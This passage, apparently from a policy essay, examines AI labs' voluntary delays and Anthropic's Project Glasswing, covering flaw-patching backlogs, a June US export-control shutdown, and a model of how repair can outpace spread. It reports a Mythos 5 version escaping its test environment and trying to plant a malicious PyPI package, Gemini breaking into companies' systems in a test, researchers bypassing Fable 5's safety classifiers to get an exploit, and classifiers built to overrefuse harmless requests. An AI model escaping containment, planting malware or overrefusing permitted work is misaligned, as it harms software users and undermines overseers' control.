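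OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the weaker evidence. The company was worried about unauthorised behaviour, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so any careful manufacturer might have done the same. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally. Putting off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety may have cost the company more.

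Anthropic's delay looks more like a real sacrifice. Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

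Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are so close together. If METR is right that Anthropic now works twice as fast as it did a year earlier, the delay could set it back by about 12 weeks of progress at its earlier pace. The actual loss is smaller because smaller research projects continued. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's rise can have many causes, but it is some evidence against the idea that share prices always fall when companies show restraint.

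The delay didn't start a wider pause. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports. They were proposing a rule for the future, whereas Anthropic had put off work it could have done that month. The delay was also short compared with the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei thinks is necessary. Even one year would be almost nine times as long.

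Rivals also cannot rely on each other to report problems promptly. In September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Companies that learn of accidents four months late will find it hard to trust that everyone is showing restraint.

These cases suggest that a company will accept a few weeks' delay on its own when it is worried and can choose when to resume. They provide little evidence that it would accept a year's delay while its rivals kept working.

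### The missing members

The member a coalition most needs to add depends on what the coalition wants to prevent. To slow frontier AI development, it most needs the American government. Most of the leading developers are American, including Google and Meta, and the government could bind all of these companies with one law. It could also grant the antitrust exemption that companies need before they agree on limits themselves.

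To prevent a dangerous open release, the coalition most needs the Chinese companies that publish near-frontier models, such as Moonshot, and the Chinese government, which can give them orders. Even perfect restraint by American companies would do little to stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, beyond leaving it less to copy.

American companies already have a reason to support a law on AI. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it could expect them to apply to its competitors too, and a similar law on AI would let the more cautious companies slow down without falling behind the others. Their support may not be enough, because Trump promised at the November summit in Shenzhen to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". But his administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June when it feared cyberattacks, so an American law to prevent specific attacks seems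 more likely to win his support than an international agreement to slow down.

The obvious inducement for China is computing power. The United States could license Chinese developers to rent more of it if they had their models tested and withheld the weights of any that failed. Rented computing suits this bargain better than exported chips because the provider can cut it off. But the offer would give up some of the American lead that Amodei wants to widen. China might also value the offer less over time, since Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy. Chinese developers would also have reason to doubt that the access would last, because the United States has changed its chip rules so many times.

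A more modest first offer would be help with testing and early warning of software flaws that criminals could use. China has its own hospitals and power stations to protect, so it would benefit even if it distrusted the United States. Chinese developers have also made promises of this general kind before. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 a group of 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar ones through a national industry association.

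Information alone probably wouldn't persuade a company to withhold a model that could make it famous. The coalition would also need a penalty, such as barring cloud companies in its members' countries from hosting untested models. This would reduce what a developer could earn by publishing a model's weights, though it would not stop a terrorist who had downloaded them. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade limits on outsiders with payments to poorer members, but its members had already agreed that CFCs were dangerous, while American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release.

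## What the delay buys, tested on AI that finds software flaws

Governments have not agreed which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release. In April 2026, Anthropic made that decision itself for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had built that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks to exploit them. It kept the model off general sale and gave it to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The project is a rare chance to see how a coalition uses an adaptation buffer.

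### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

In a typical flaw, a program sets aside memory for 64 characters but never checks whether the input is longer. A 65th character then overwrites something else in memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. To find such a flaw, a model reads the code, looks for places where a check may be missing, and writes an exploit, a small program that confirms the flaw by breaking in. A defender can use the exploit to understand the flaw and test a repair, called a patch, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break into other people's computers.

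Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits by itself 72.4% of the time, while its earlier model Opus 4.6 almost never did, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It built an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

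### Who got access

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 partners. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) notes that they included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, which would normally compete for such technology. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Many ran or supplied essential services such as power, water and health care, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

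A group of 200 can protect far more people than its own staff and customers, because a patch from Microsoft or Apple is available to everyone who uses the product. But Anthropic chose the members, and some of those it left out had a strong claim to access. The Next Web (2026) reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on. At that point no European institution could see the findings.

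Anthropic offered ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May. The two sides argued for months about the scope of that access, and ENISA began testing the next version, Mythos 5, only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA. According to an unnamed source, it also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British AI institute that had been among the first to test the original (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). NATO also joined. Techzine says ENISA may use the model only for defence.

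Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need tools this strong.

### A queue for repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The web company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check the total, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

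Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. These are the company's counts for flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
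| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, most without outside review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month, while the number of reports grew by about 650 a month. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the same patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

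In May, Anthropic said there were few patches partly because most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. That explanation has weakened because, even if every patch by November had gone to a flaw reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of those reports after more than five months. The true share may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports were duplicates.

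The main limit is how fast people can check and patch the flaws. In an outside review, somebody reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent by November had been through this. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, who had to do the checking themselves. Maintainers then have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw that Mythos found. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

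### What outsiders found

In November, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic records individual flaws. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had not answered the magazine's questions when the article appeared. Anthropic reports that 94% of reviewed findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

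The model also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both the model and a maintainer, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as real but minor.

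So the backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests, but false and trivial reports still take up maintainers' time. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. They also check the results, which gets around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers. Money could help. The Atlantic Council reports that seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in March to help open-source maintainers handle reports. If the 680 projects in Anthropic's November count had shared it equally, each would have received about $18,000, far less than one full-time engineer costs.

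### Where repairs went faster

Companies that own their code and employ people to fix it have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle began releasing security patches monthly instead of quarterly.

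Glasswing deserves only part of the credit for the increase, which Microsoft attributes to AI bug hunting in general. Defenders can do much of this work with publicly available models. Anthropic says customers of its security product used one such model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched from Anthropic's reports in a year. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

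A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, and its customers then had to test and install them.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic tried to widen access to its next model by adding safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored Fable 5 and blocked requests that looked like hacking. The classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, because Anthropic preferred refusing too much to refusing too little.

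Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

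Officials and the company disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" and had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. Officials also believed that the method gave access to the stronger model's full hacking ability. A source close to Anthropic said the government gave no details in its first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

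Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

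On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

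Anthropic's later tests support its position. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published evidence for its view. If Anthropic is right, the order took a useful tool from defenders, while attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

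### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets the department tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence because a foreign military or intelligence service might use it. The department regularly sends such letters to chipmakers about particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never sent one covering every foreigner.

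Both powers apply to exports, but someone who types a question into a model receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using a model this way to renting a computer over the internet, which the department had treated as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But its rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the program's original code. The department's November rule on rented chips raises a similar legal question.

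An American company with employees in Canada sued over the order (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Because the department withdrew the order a week later, a court may never decide whether it was legal. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore shut down a model worldwide within hours, without publishing a reason or consulting anyone who depended on it.

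### Defenders abroad

The order hurt American allies as well as rivals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models held back allies' cyber capabilities. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The interruption also outlasted the order for foreign members of Glasswing. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing access for the others with the government.

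The German Marshall Fund concludes that the United States and its allies need a forum to settle such disputes before anyone cuts off access. It thinks existing export-control groups are too slow for AI, partly because they decide by consensus. Its proposal would let partners state their case, but it would bind the United States only if Washington agreed to give up some freedom to act alone.

### OpenAI's version

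OpenAI also staged the release of a model good at hacking, but at the government's request. In late June it showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do, then released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step and hoped to make the model widely available within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic* reports that OpenAI has also given ENISA access to a later model, GPT-6 Astra, so the agency can compare the two companies' models.

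The two approaches suit different purposes. A few weeks is long enough for partners to test a model's safeguards and warn the government about a serious weakness. It is too short to fix many software flaws, because a serious one may take two weeks to patch after somebody has found, checked and reported it. Anthropic gave its partners months, but it also kept an unusually useful model from almost everybody else.

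### How soon others caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already be one. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Said Its AI Found 'Thousands' of Zero-Days* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in simulated attacks, with a success rate of 71.4%. The account is second-hand, and the website is critical of Anthropic. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by 12 June, so if the account is right, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about two months at most. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts there was any lead, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

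A closed rival does not end the buffer, because OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close criminals' accounts. An open-weight equivalent would come much closer to ending it. The UK institute estimates that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Direct evidence that open models are catching up is weaker. Kimi K2.7 could repeat what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but that was an easy test. The German Marshall Fund says Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can, but it does not expect them to match Mythos 5 soon.

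Open models help defenders too. A company in Europe that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have downloaded a Chinese model and used it to search its own code for flaws, and no American official could have stopped it. It is hard to tell how many flaws defenders have fixed this way, because the published counts come mainly from companies that sell closed models, and people who run an open model on their own computers don't have to report what they do with it.

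### Whether AI is causing more attacks

Attackers have begun to use AI. In November, Google and its security company Mandiant reported that some attackers let AI agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. At least one group no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into an attack (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). By comparing the program before and after the patch, an AI agent can find the flaw that was repaired and then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Every extra patch that defenders publish also gives attackers a clue, and faster attacks make it more dangerous to delay installing it.

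Flaws also stay secret for less time. The maintainers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control distant computers, say that after an AI tool finds a flaw, a different researcher sometimes finds it too. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Hackaday reports that in November somebody leaked a serious flaw in the programming language Java before its planned announcement, and the companies responsible had to publish fixes the same day. The traditional 90 days for fixing a flaw before it is made public may now be too long.

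But the available figures do not show that AI has caused a general rise in attacks. Of the roughly 95,000 software flaws that researchers catalogued between January and mid-November 2026, the American government knew of only about 200 that attackers had used. That figure leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and it counts each flaw once, even if the flaw affects thousands of organisations. To blame AI for a rise, researchers would need comparable counts of attacks before and after April, and some way to tell which attackers had used AI.

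Some of the largest incidents also look fairly traditional. In November an attacker broke into Optimizely, a company whose code runs on other companies' websites, and planted malicious code affecting 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. Part of the attack targeted versions of Apple's phone software from 2018 to 2023. One might expect an attacker with a frontier model to target newer versions.

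Some of the clearest cases of AI attacking by itself came from developers' own tests. A version of Mythos 5 escaped its test environment and tried to plant a malicious package in PyPI, a library where programmers download code.

### Whether repair can outpace spread

A buffer works if defenders repair the flaws that matter before attackers can find them. Suppose that defenders start with *B* flaws that a new model could find, repair *r* of them a month, and have *L* months before attackers get an equivalent. New code adds another *n* flaws a month. The number left when the buffer ends is:

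flaws left = *B* + (*n* − *r*) × *L*

The following numbers are purely illustrative. They assume 3,000 flaws at the start and no new ones.

| Repairs a month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| 250 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

If defenders repair 250 flaws a month, doubling either the lag or the rate of repair clears the backlog. If they repair only 100 a month, six extra months of delay let them fix only 600 more. If new code adds more than 100 flaws a month, the total then grows however long the delay lasts. A government that secures a delay but doesn't fund repairs may therefore gain little.

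If users take two months to install each patch, only the repairs from the first four months of a six-month buffer protect them before it ends. At 250 repairs a month, that leaves 2,000 dangerous flaws instead of 1,500. An attacker may need only one of them, so repairing half the flaws does not halve the risk. But attackers have so far used very few of the flaws they could use, so defenders can gain a lot by first repairing the ones attackers are most likely to use.

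By this measure, the buffer that began in April has helped large software companies more than open-source maintainers. The companies had the staff to use it and fixed many flaws, though they might have fixed many of these with other models. The maintainers fell further behind, and their code also runs inside the companies' products. More people to check reports and write patches would help them more than extra time.

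### Why biology may need longer

Once a software company writes a patch, it can send copies to a billion devices at almost no cost. A vaccine needs trials, factories and someone to give each dose. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but it still took longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag on cyber tasks, and most of the world's population had yet to receive a first dose.

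Defenders in biology also have less to work on during a buffer. Mythos can find a faulty line of code, and an engineer can correct it before anyone attacks. If a model identified a possible new virus, doctors could not correct the human body in the same way. They could start work on a vaccine, but there may be too many possible viruses to make one for each. Much of the preparation has to be general, such as better ventilation and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and most of it takes years to build.

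If materials and laboratory skill remain hard to get, the buffer in biology will be longer than the lag between models, and DNA screening could lengthen it further. Governments can also start preparing before any model reaches the dangerous level, whereas Glasswing's partners started searching for software flaws only after Mythos existed.
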